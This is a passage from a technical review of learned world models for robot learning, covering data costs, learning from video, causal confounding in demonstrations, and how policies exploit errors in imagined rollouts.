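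An outside audit suggests that the model needs plentiful data. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ANYmal D model, starting from the recording its developers had released, which holds 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds, of steady trotting without a fall. Singh trained models from scratch, and every policy trained inside them fell over or stood still in a separate physics simulation. The amount of data may not be the only cause, because at least one of these models predicted a single step more accurately than the released model, which did produce walking policies. The Go1 learned from a similar amount of data, but it had the equations of motion and could collect new data whenever its policy changed.

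*Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (Heyrman and Hutter, November 2026) extended the approach to stairs, gaps and obstacles. Its model learns only how the robot responds to the ground, and looks up the ground's shape in the simulator's map instead of predicting it. A simulated ANYmal D reached the same level of difficulty as with PPO in a tenth of the simulator steps, and the same number of training rounds took about a fifth of the time. In tests it reached 91% of its goals, against 81% for PPO, although PPO ran with its default settings. The saving is again in simulator steps, but unlike in *Robotic World Model*, it also shortens training.

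*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison on a real robot arm. It tested HIL-SERL with and without imagined data from a large video model on five tasks, using the same arm and 20 demonstrations. With the imagined data, average success rose from 56% to 82% and average training time fell from 83 to 64 minutes. HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where every policy succeeded every time, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap. The experiment still supports the weak version of the argument, because the robot kept practising in the real world and the model supplemented the data from that practice.

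In *DayDreamer*, the policy trains on imagined rollouts, which the model generates. A model can also help without them. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) uses a model's internal predictions as extra inputs to a policy that learns from real recordings. This makes it harder to classify methods as model-based or model-free.

### A break-even calculation

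Saving real samples is worthwhile only if the imagined ones cost less than the real ones they replace. Suppose, using invented prices, that learning a task directly takes 100,000 real steps at 1 cent each, or $1,000. Fitting and checking a model instead takes 25,000 real steps, or $250, and the policy then takes a million imagined steps.

If an imagined step costs 0.01 cent, the million steps cost $100 and the total is $350. If it costs 0.1 cent, they cost $1,000 and the total is $1,250, so the model loses. In general, a model pays for itself when

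*N*_i · *c*_i < (*N*_d − *N*_m) · *c*_r

Here *N*_i is the number of imagined steps, *N*_d is the number of real steps needed without the model, and *N*_m is the number needed with it. An imagined step costs *c*_i and a real step costs *c*_r. In the example, the model saves 75,000 real steps worth $750, so it breaks even when an imagined step costs 0.075 cents.

Small models cost far below that limit. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, the five minutes of policy training for ANYmal D cost about 17 cents. That training covered at least one update of 409,600 steps, so each step cost less than a thousandth of a cent. A video model that took 1.8 seconds on the same processor to generate a step would cost 0.1 cent per step, which is above the limit.

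The result also changes with the other assumptions. In this table, an imagined step costs 0.01 cent except where stated:

| Assumption | Learning directly | Learning a model first |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $1,000 | $350 |
| An imagined step costs 0.1 cent | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| A real step costs 0.1 cent | $100 | $125 |
| The model needs 120,000 real steps | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| The model needs 120,000 real steps but serves two tasks | $2,000 | $1,450 |
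| Direct learning needs only 20,000 real steps | $200 | $350 |

The calculation for two tasks allows 5,000 extra real steps to check the model on the second task, and another million imagined ones.

### When a model saves nothing

If the physics is more complicated than the task, learning a model may take 120,000 steps where learning a policy takes 100,000. Bark mulch shifts unpredictably under a robot's feet, and modeling where each piece goes would take a huge amount of data. Yet the A1 learned to kick its way through mulch in about as many steps as it needed on a flat floor. A good model would ignore most of the bark and predict only its effect on the robot, but it has to learn which details to ignore. For such cases, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that skips the physics and learns to predict only the total reward for a given setting of the policy.

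Even if a model takes more real samples to learn than a single policy, it can reduce the total needed over several tasks, because the robot learns the physics only once. A factory that wants a robot to insert one type of plug for the next five years may never need the model again, so it would do better to train the policy directly, unless the model takes few real samples to learn.

The last row of the table matches what happened with the A1. A model-free method that reuses its old data thoroughly needs far fewer new steps, which leaves much less for a learned model to save. Comparing a model-based method with a model-free one such as PPO, which discards each batch of data after a few passes, therefore exaggerates the benefit of a model on a physical robot.

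These calculations assume that no real step damages the robot. Suppose instead that it needs a $5,000 repair every 100,000 real steps on average. That adds 5 cents to the cost of each real step, so direct learning costs $6,000. Learning a model first costs $2,500, even if each imagined step costs 0.1 cent, the price at which it was the more expensive option before.

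## How much a robot can learn before it acts

A robot would need the least practice if its world model could learn from data the robot didn't have to collect by trial and error. People have already filmed a lot of the physical world. If the model could learn from those videos how objects behave, the robot would need practice only to learn what its own commands do.

### Twenty hours at the wheel

LeCun's most frequent example is the learner driver. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. LeCun thinks this is because the teenager already knows how the world behaves, mostly from watching it, so practice is only needed to learn what the pedals and the steering wheel do.

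His April 2026 slides support this with an estimate of how much a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake about 16,000 hours. Two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second, would deliver 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time. That is slightly more than the text used to train a large language model (0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes), which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

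The byte count is weak evidence because most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier. A bigger problem is that children spend those 16,000 hours grabbing, dropping and crawling, so much of what they see results from their own actions. The 17-year-old has also spent years moving around obstacles on foot, and perhaps on a bicycle. The example is good evidence that prior knowledge drastically reduces the practice needed, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from watching.

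LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation and an intervention and predicts the outcome of the intervention. A robot may not be able to learn such a model from watching alone, because ordinary video shows outcomes but doesn't record anyone's commands.

### Watching first, then 62 hours of robot data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, divided the learning into two stages to get around this. The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video, with no actions attached. The researchers hide patches of a clip and train a network to fill them in, by minimising

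‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

Here *x* is the clip with patches missing, *y* is the complete clip and Δ marks where the missing patches are. The encoder *E* turns video into a list of features, and *P* predicts the features of the missing patches. *Ē* is a slowly updated copy of *E*, which helps stop *E* from making the prediction trivial by producing the same features for every clip. Because the network predicts features instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass.

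In the second stage, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a smaller network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves. They train it on just under 62 hours of teleoperated recordings from Droid, a public dataset. Each action is the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next. The recordings include failures, and the training uses no rewards or task labels.

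To carry out a task, the robot receives a photograph of the result. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

‖*P*(*a*_{1:T}; *s*_k, *z*_k) − *z*_g‖₁

where *s*_k is the gripper's current state, *z*_k holds the features of the current camera image and *z*_g those of the goal photograph. It samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples again around them and repeats this for ten rounds. As usual in model-predictive control, the arm makes only the first move before planning again.

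Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, and collected no data there beforehand. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had been pretrained on over a million robot trajectories and that they then trained to imitate the Droid recordings. Each figure below averages 20 attempts, ten per laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
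| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

At four frames a second, 62 hours of recordings contain nearly 900,000 time steps, far more than the roughly 20,000 it took a quadruped to learn to walk. But someone else had already made the recordings, and the same ones were used for every task in both laboratories. The two arms in the test needed no real-world samples of their own beforehand.

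The system still needed human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the planner two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Without them, it would have had to plan further ahead, where prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The base of the arm was also often out of the camera's view, so the model could not infer which direction a command would move the gripper. The researchers fixed this with a little real-world trial and error, moving the camera by hand to several positions until one worked.

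Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC also took 16 seconds per action, or nearly five minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place attempt. Cosmos, a video-generating model, needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. It had trained on 20 million hours of video and then on the same Droid data, so more video doesn't guarantee a better planner. Neither comparison isolates how much the video stage contributed to V-JEPA 2-AC.

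### Guessing the actions in human video

In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract more information from video by inferring what the people in it were doing. They gathered 44,711 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, factories and schools. Almost none of it included measurements of hand movements.

They therefore trained a network to compress each pair of consecutive frames, *f*_t and *f*_{t+1}, into a code *â* of 32 numbers. A second network receives the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the second frame. Training maximises

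E[log *p*(*f*_{t+1} | *â*, *f*_t)] − *β* · *D*_KL(*q*(*â* | *f*_t, *f*_{t+1}) ‖ *p*(*â*))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises codes that carry a lot of information. The decoder already has the first frame, so a small code is best used to describe what changed, which in first-person video is mainly the camera wearer's movement. Gao and colleagues call this code a latent action, and their world model learns to predict video from latent actions. To adapt the model to a particular robot, they replace the layer that takes in actions and train the whole model on that robot's recordings and real commands.

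To measure what the latent actions add, they pretrained models in several ways, gave all of them the same robot data afterwards, and tested them on a humanoid robot handling unfamiliar objects. The scores are in decibels, and a higher score means that the predicted video is closer to the real one:

| Extra training on human video | Laboratory objects | Household objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
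| Video only | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with measured hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Training on video without actions helped a little on one test and not at all on the other. Latent actions recovered most of the benefit of measuring the hands. All the gains are small. Latent actions added 0.39 decibels on household objects, which is roughly 9% less squared error. Every row also started from a model already trained on general video, so the table shows only what more video adds.

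A subtler problem with inferring an action from its result is that the code can include part of the outcome, because the encoder uses the frame after the movement. A hand that closes on a jar and lifts it may get a different code from a hand that closes the same way and slips. A robot's command doesn't include the outcome, because the robot issues it before the outcome is known. Training on the robot's own recordings has to correct for this difference.

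For a test on a real robot, the researchers trained the model on recordings of that robot packing fruit. The model then chose among actions proposed by five versions of a fruit-packing policy, and success rose by 17% over the best single version. The researchers report that the model does poorly on unusual actions such as slapping, and that policies succeed more often in its predictions than in reality.

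### When closing the gripper always works

That optimism fits an old objection to learning from observation. Watching shows which events go together, but a robot needs to know what its action will cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance of outcome *s′* in recordings where somebody took action *a* in state *s*. *P*(*s′* | *s*, do(*a*)) is the chance of *s′* if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, regardless of why anyone took it before. A planner needs the second quantity, but recordings directly provide only the first.

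Suppose people teach a robot to pick up a block by demonstration. Closing the gripper lifts the block whenever the fingers are well placed, and never otherwise. The demonstrators reach 1,000 moments when they could close it. They close it in the 500 where the fingers are well placed and adjust the arm in the other 500. In the recordings, the block rises every time the gripper closes, so a model that fits them perfectly can predict that closing always lifts the block. But a robot that closed the gripper at all 1,000 moments would lift the block only half the time.

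What it would take to correct the model depends on whether its camera shows where the fingers are:

| Who closes the gripper, and when | Closings | Lifts | Prediction if the fingers are hidden | Prediction for badly placed fingers, if visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people, only when well placed | 500 | 500 | 100% | no data |
| Clumsy people, also in 50 bad cases | 550 | 500 | 91% | 0% |
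| A robot, at 500 random moments | 500 | 250 | 50% | 0% |

If the fingers are visible, the only problem is that the careful demonstrations lack examples of bad closings. The model's predictions about bad closings are therefore guesses, but a few clumsy demonstrators are enough to correct them. If the fingers are hidden, clumsy demonstrations barely help, because the demonstrators still mostly close the gripper when they can see that it will work. A million more recordings of the same kind would still give 91%. But if the robot closed the gripper at five random moments, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that all five succeeded and left the mistake undiscovered.

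Some models predict success when the robot fails. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that was given an instruction stating that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but generated a convincing lift. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this problem on a physical arm that picks up a cup. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, a model predicted an outcome closer to success for 27 of 30 action sequences that had failed.

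They remedied this by running altered versions of successful demonstrations to see what happened. In each, they changed the actions from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the cup too early. Training on these results cut the number of wrongly optimistic predictions from 27 to 10, and to 12 in a second model trained the same way.

The kind of failure mattered. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared their altered demonstrations with an equal number of failures produced by a policy. With the altered demonstrations, the model valued successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones on average, compared with 0.014 with the policy's failures. An altered demonstration shows how the result changes when only the action changes, which a single ordinary failure can't show. However, the altered demonstrations also led the model to wrongly predict failure more often,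 for 38% of successful attempts on the tasks it had trained for, up from 31%.

### When recordings are enough

A model can still learn what an action causes from other people's recordings alone if those recordings meet three conditions.

The recordings must contain the actions, or enough information to recover them. Teleoperation logs do, and DreamDojo's latent actions are an approximate substitute.

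Nothing missing from the recordings may influence both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome. If that holds, then

*P*(*s′* | *s*, do(*a*)) = *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

and the difference between seeing and doing disappears. The hidden fingers break this condition. So would an operator who stands beside the robot and can see round an object that blocks the camera.

Researchers have studied this most closely for policies that imitate people, which the same hidden causes can mislead. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving an imitator more information could make it perform worse, because it relied on the wrong cues. They corrected this by letting the imitator act or by questioning the expert. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test of whether imitation can work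 when learner and expert sense different things, but the test requires a correct diagram of what affects what. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates causes that the expert can see from causes that nobody sees. A learner can partly reconstruct the causes the expert sees from the expert's earlier movements. For example, if an operator keeps nudging the arm to the left, the fingers were probably too far to the right.

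The recordings must also cover the actions the robot will try, in the situations where it will try them. Assran and colleagues limited each move to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in their data. Failed grasps are a more serious gap, since people mostly record successes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) points out that if nobody carried out an action, there is no video of its consequences.

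Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, measured the effect in simulated scenes that included both failed and successful grasps. Two of the five pretrained world models they tested predicted the movement of objects slightly worse than repeating the first frame would. One of these, DreamDojo, had an average error of 9.57, against 9.38 for the repeated frame. Even the best model was only 10.4% better than the repeated frame. Zhao and colleagues then made simulated grasps go wrong on purpose, by shifting the gripper or closing it at the wrong time. Training on these grasps, with extra emphasis on the objects and points of contact, reduced one model's error by 28% and also improved its predictions of real failure videos. But DreamDojo's error on objects rose to 11.62, so the same data do not help every model. Simulated failures supply the missing examples without any real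 breakage, provided that the simulator models contact physics accurately.

It is also difficult to collect data in advance that covers the states a robot will reach, because its policy reaches new ones as it improves. In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep correcting their model with real steps from the policy they are training. In the WorldSample experiments, Xue and colleagues found that the robot's own rollouts made its model far more accurate than demonstrations did.

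### The kitten that could not walk

A stronger objection is that no recording would be enough, because perception depends on acting. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other round in a basket, so both had much the same view. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the sides apart, but those carried in the basket gave no sign that they could.

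*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews this and related work. In one follow-up, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. Held also tested people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They adapted if they walked about, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether someone else pushed it or they controlled it themselves.

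Other laboratories had difficulty repeating some of these results, particularly those of the kitten study. In a later version, some kittens sat still and watched toy cars race round a track, while others could start their cart by lifting their heads. Neither group walked, yet both learned to judge depth. The experimenters concluded that the original passengers had failed because they were paying less attention. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so explore in a limited way. They also report another interpretation of the original result, in which the passengers saw perfectly well but had never learned to connect what they saw to movements of their legs.

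Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the role of action in human perception. They blindfolded 35 pairs of volunteers and gave each person a device whose vibration strength depended on the distance to an object. The two devices were fixed to the same bar. One person moved the bar to judge which of two objects was wider, while the other's hand went along passively and received the same vibrations. Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that controlling the bar made a difference, although several people reported using tricks that didn't depend on perceiving space. Even so, *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* presents the carousel as a clear demonstration that perception and action must develop together.

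The comparison with robots is a loose one. The kitten in the basket received the sights that went with walking but no record of the leg movements that produced them. In this it resembled a model trained on video alone, which gained little or nothing in Gao and colleagues' tests. V-JEPA 2-AC received the motor commands together with the images. A kitten can't receive another kitten's motor commands, but a robot arm can use those recorded from another arm built like it, so the robot that learns from the recordings doesn't have to be the one that acted to produce them.

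### What a capable agent must already know

Another challenge to the contrast between acting and understanding comes from the proof in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains a world model. Each goal in the theorem is a sequence of up to *n* steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must reach each goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible probability. Then anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can work out every transition probability *P* to within

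√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The method estimates an unknown probability, such as the chance that a certain push slides a cup, by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Over 100 pushes, one goal is for the cup to slide at most 30 times, and the other is for it to slide more than 30 times. A competent agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and therefore which is more likely to be met. Raising the number from 30 until the agent switches goals gives an estimate of the probability. For a push that works half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when *n* is 10, 0.07 when *n* is 100 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,000.

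A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its behaviour, so the agent need not have learned them. The main theorem also doesn't cover a policy that HIL-SERL trains to insert one memory card, because that policy has only one goal.

The result undermines Brooks's suggestion that an agent could become generally capable without learning how the world behaves. But it does not favour learning from observation. In the paper's experiment, with 20 states and five actions, the agents learned from the results of random actions. The theorem shows only that the policy contains information about how the world behaves, not that the agent uses it to plan or could warn anyone of an accident. The paper concludes that some learning during interaction will be necessary where people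 cannot build an accurate model in advance.

The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which no robot with a camera does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments. Like many exploration guarantees, the proof also assumes that every mistake can be undone. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible mistakes, such as breaking a cup, where a robot most needs to know the outcome before it acts.

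## How errors in a learned model mislead the robot

The case for learning a model first also assumes that what a robot practises in the model will work on the physical machine. No learned model is exact, and even small errors can undermine this assumption because they can build up as each prediction in a rollout starts from the one before it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and *R*, and is weighted by a factor *γ* for each step that precedes it. A policy's value is then at most *R*/(1 − *γ*), or 100*R* if *γ* is 0.99. Let *ε* be the model's worst error on any single step, measured as total variation, which is the largest gap between the probability the model gives an event and the event's true probability. If *ε* is 0.01 and the model gives a cup a 5% chance of tipping over, the true chance is between 4% and 6%.

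A standard result limits how badly the model can misjudge a policy:

|*V*_model − *V*_real| ≤ *γεR*/(1 − *γ*)²

On each step, the error can shift at most a share *ε* of the probability from the best possible future to the worst. Those futures differ in value by at most *R*/(1 − *γ*), and this difference is discounted by *γ* because they begin one step later. The same error can occur on every later step, and summing the discounted effects gives another factor of 1/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.01, the limit is 99*R*. The bound therefore does not rule out a model that is never more than one percentage point wrong about a single step but is wrong about nearly the whole value of a policy.

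The true worst case is about half as bad, because the bound counts some of the loss more than once. An imagined rollout can depart from reality only once, and counting only that first departure replaces one factor of 1 − *γ* in the denominator with 1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*), which lowers the limit to about 50*R*. A simple example reaches this limit. Suppose a robot earns *R* for every step it stays upright and has a 1% chance per step of falling and never getting up, but the model never predicts a fall. The policy is then worth 100*R* in the model but only about 50*R* in reality.

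### Short rollouts from real states

One remedy is to stop each rollout before errors build up. MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) starts each rollout in the learned model from a state the agent has actually visited and continues it for only a few steps. A critic estimates the reward beyond those steps. Because every rollout starts from a real state, errors in one do not carry over to the next.

The same worst-case reasoning shows how much this can help. The table again uses *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.01, and assumes a critic that is exactly right about the real world:

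| Imagined steps | Greatest chance that the rollout has departed from reality | Greatest error in the policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1*R* |
| 5 | 5% | 5*R* |
| 16, as in *DayDreamer* | 15% | 14*R* |
| 100, as for ANYmal D | 63% | 43*R* |
| No limit | 100% | 50*R* |

In practice, the critic has errors too, and shorter rollouts depend on it more. Short rollouts also stay close to states the robot has already reached, so the robot may need several rounds of real data to learn a long new behaviour.

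### Optimisation finds the errors

The bound applies to any fixed policy, but training selects policies by how well they do in the model. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each really worth 10, using a model whose estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the highest estimate will be about 12.5. With 10,000 plans, it rises to nearly 13.9, while the chosen plan is still worth 10. Considering more plans therefore increases the overestimate without improving the result. Training a policy in the model has the same effect, because each update favours whatever the model scores highly.

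*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be good enough to compare existing policies and still be a bad place to train one. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in a video model and 120 times on a real robot. The success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. That is encouraging for evaluation, though it rests on only six pairs of success rates. Further training in the same model could still lead a policy into errors that the tested policies did not trigger.

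A common defence is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be unreliable:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*)

Here *u* measures uncertainty, for example by how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ, and *λ* sets the degree of caution. MoDem-V2 similarly lowered the scores of plans for which its critics gave differing estimates.

This caution can keep the robot from discovering better actions. Suppose a familiar push is worth 5, and the model predicts that an unfamiliar one is worth 8, with an uncertainty of 2. If *λ* is 1, the unfamiliar push scores 6 and the robot tries it. If *λ* is 2, it scores 4 and the robot chooses the familiar push. If the prediction was right, the robot then gives up 3 every time and never collects the data that would show the unfamiliar push is better. R-MAX instead adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions.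 A robot that alternates between imagined and real practice may need a penalty while it trains in the model and some willingness to try unfamiliar actions when it collects new data.

The penalty also misses errors that all the models share. Models trained on the same careful demonstrations may all predict that closing the gripper lifts the block, and their agreement makes *u* small.

### Success that exists only in the model

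In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied exploitation in a model that generates video. They use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between what the model shows and what would happen if the robot took the same actions. In their example, the video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper fails.

Such a video can do more harm than an ordinary prediction error because of how the policy learns. The policy makes a group of imagined attempts from the same starting point, and a classifier gives each one a reward of 1 if the generated images show success and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

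*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Attempts with a positive *A* become more likely. In a group of eight attempts, each success has an *A* of 1 if four succeed, but 2.6 if only one does. A single false success therefore has the most influence on a task where the policy rarely succeeds.

WoVR tries to keep these false successes rare. The video model always receives the real first frame of the attempt along with its most recent frames, which helps stop the scene from drifting. It is trained with some noise in the recent frames so that it can work from its own imperfect output. Many imagined attempts also start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model does not have to generate the earlier part of the attempt. After a period of imagined practice, the improved policy collects new data outside the model, which the researchers use to update the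 model.

WoVR tested its method on LIBERO, four groups of ten simulated tasks that stood in for the real world. A policy that had seen one demonstration of each task succeeded 40.5% of the time. With 2,500 attempts per group, WoVR raised this to 69.5%. Direct practice with the same number of attempts raised it only to 44.6%, but the method used for that practice learns only from fresh data, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of learning a model.

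The researchers also removed parts of the method on two of the four groups:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before practice | 50.0% |
| WoVR, with all its data from the original policy | 77.5% |
| WoVR, always starting from the beginning of the task | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

Most of the gain remained without either measure. The 77.5% version used as much data as the full one, so the extra five points came from collecting some of the data with the improved policy. Before that update, success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting the model.

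The policies also improved on real robots, which made 30 attempts at each task. Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper. An earlier method that practised in a video model without these safeguards reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how far the policy may fall short of the best one in the real world.

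*WoVR+*, by some of the same researchers, extends the method to a longer task. A robot with two arms has to position the base of a box, put a phone in it, turn the lid over and close it, which takes about 700 control steps. When the model generated the whole attempt, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of practising in it, and then tested each policy in 20 real attempts:

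| Imagined practice | Complete successes |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Whole task, reward at the end | 50% |
| Whole task, reward after each stage | 55% |
| Final stage only | 50% |
| Separate stages, the later ones less often | 20% |
| Separate stages, all equally often | 75% |

The policy with 75% success had four more successes than the one with 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that short rollouts did not help by themselves. The bottom two versions both practised each stage separately, starting from real recordings. One practised the later stages only as often as complete imagined attempts reached them, and it finished the final stage in 4 of the 18 attempts that got that far. The other practised every stage equally and finished the final stage in 15 of 16.

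If no real attempt has reached the final stage, the robot also has no recorded state from which to start practising it.

### Videos that ignore the action

A model may also generate convincing video in which the arm does not follow the robot's commands. Researchers often miss this because they test models on demonstrations like those in the training data, where a model can predict the right movement without using the commands, simply by predicting the usual one.

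*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test that also includes less familiar actions. It has 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks. Some come straight from demonstrations. The others are slightly altered demonstrations, demonstrations replayed from the wrong starting state, actions chosen by a learned policy, and samples from the whole range of movements the arm can make. A physics simulator runs every sequence, including those that fail, so each generated video can be compared with the correct outcome.

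The test checks whether the video is sharp and smooth and whether the arm remains intact and visible. It then estimates the gripper's path from the video and compares it with the true path, allowing for differences in timing. At each matched moment, the error is

*d* = √( *w*_p² ‖*p̂* − *p*‖² + *w*_R² *θ*² )

where *p̂* and *p* are the gripper positions in the generated and true videos, *θ* is the angle between their orientations, and *w*_p and *w*_R are weights. The score is the average error along the path, or a fixed penalty if the video fails the visual checks. Without the penalty, a model could do well on path error while the arm dissolved on screen.

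Six models trained on demonstrations all did worse on unfamiliar actions. Their error scores rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, because their paths were less accurate and more of their videos became incoherent. An error of that size can easily make a gripper miss a cup.

The researchers' remedy, WorldSync, starts with broader training data that includes the same kinds of unfamiliar action. Training on this data alone improved all six existing models. WorldSync also trains a small auxiliary network to predict the gripper's movement from the video model's internal features, which forces those features to contain information about the movement, and removes the network after training.

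A further training objective uses pairs of recordings that start from the same scene but involve different actions, *A* and *B*. The model learns to predict a quantity *v*, defined as random noise minus the encoded video *x*. When both predictions start from the same noise, it cancels out, and training minimises

‖(*v*_A − *v*_B) − (*x*_B − *x*_A)‖²

The model therefore has to reproduce the difference the action makes. A model that produced the same video for both actions would score badly, however realistic the video. Xu and colleagues' altered demonstrations provided a similar contrast, but only through the choice of data.

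On ten of the tasks, broader data cut the error by 25%, and the two new objectives together cut the remaining error by 27%. Across all 50 tasks, WorldSync's error was 23.4 millimetres, barely better than the 23.7 of DreamDojo trained on the same broader data. Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the true paths more closely than WorldSync but failed the visual checks more often. The evidence is therefore stronger for broader data than for WorldSync's design.

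Chen and colleagues then used WorldSync to improve policies for four tasks on three real robot platforms, and compared it with Ctrl-World, an existing model trained only on demonstrations. Each figure comes from 25 attempts:

| Task | Before | After practice with Ctrl-World | After practice with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing and taping a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
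| Moving bread from a toaster to a board | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Putting two pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The two models differ by only three to six attempts on any one task. But over all four tasks, WorldSync's policies succeeded 78 times in 100 and Ctrl-World's 61 times, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The policies had succeeded 59 times before any practice, so practising with Ctrl-World barely improved them. WorldSync's model had both broader data and the new objectives, so the experiment does not show why it did better.

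Even the better model produced mostly unusable practice. In a related simulated test, the researchers generated 3,000 imagined attempts per round and discarded those that made no progress or did not match their actions. In the first round, 553 of WorldSync's attempts passed, compared with 452 of Ctrl-World's.

### The mean trap

More data and better training might reduce all these errors, but a model that has learned exactly what it was trained to learn can still mislead a robot. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) call this the "mean trap" in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*.

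Their example is an agent that can reach its goal by crossing a patch of ice or by going round it. They measure time in chunks of five actions. The crossing takes 10 chunks, but half the time the agent falls through and remains stuck until the episode ends at chunk 50. On average, the direct route costs

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

chunks, whereas the detour always costs 20. The agent should go round.

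Suppose a robot can cross a surface that gives way half the time. A planner that uses a typical learned model will choose to cross, because many such models are trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average outcome. If 1 stands for getting across and 0 for falling through, a prediction of 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, so the model learns to predict 0.5. This represents a robot partway between the two outcomes, which never happens, and the planner does not account for the possible fall.

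No planner can avoid this problem if it knows only the average physics. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this with two worlds that have the same average prediction. Using the example's numbers, the crossing always takes 10 chunks in one world, while in the other the agent falls half the time. The planner can't tell the worlds apart, so it must make the same choice in both. If it crosses, it loses 10 chunks on average in the dangerous world, and if it goes round, it loses 10 in the safe one. Averaging similarly hides the danger of the door in Moldovan and Abbeel's work, but there the average was over what the robot did not know.

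Penalising disagreement between models would not solve this, because with enough data they would all predict the same midpoint, an outcome that never occurs.

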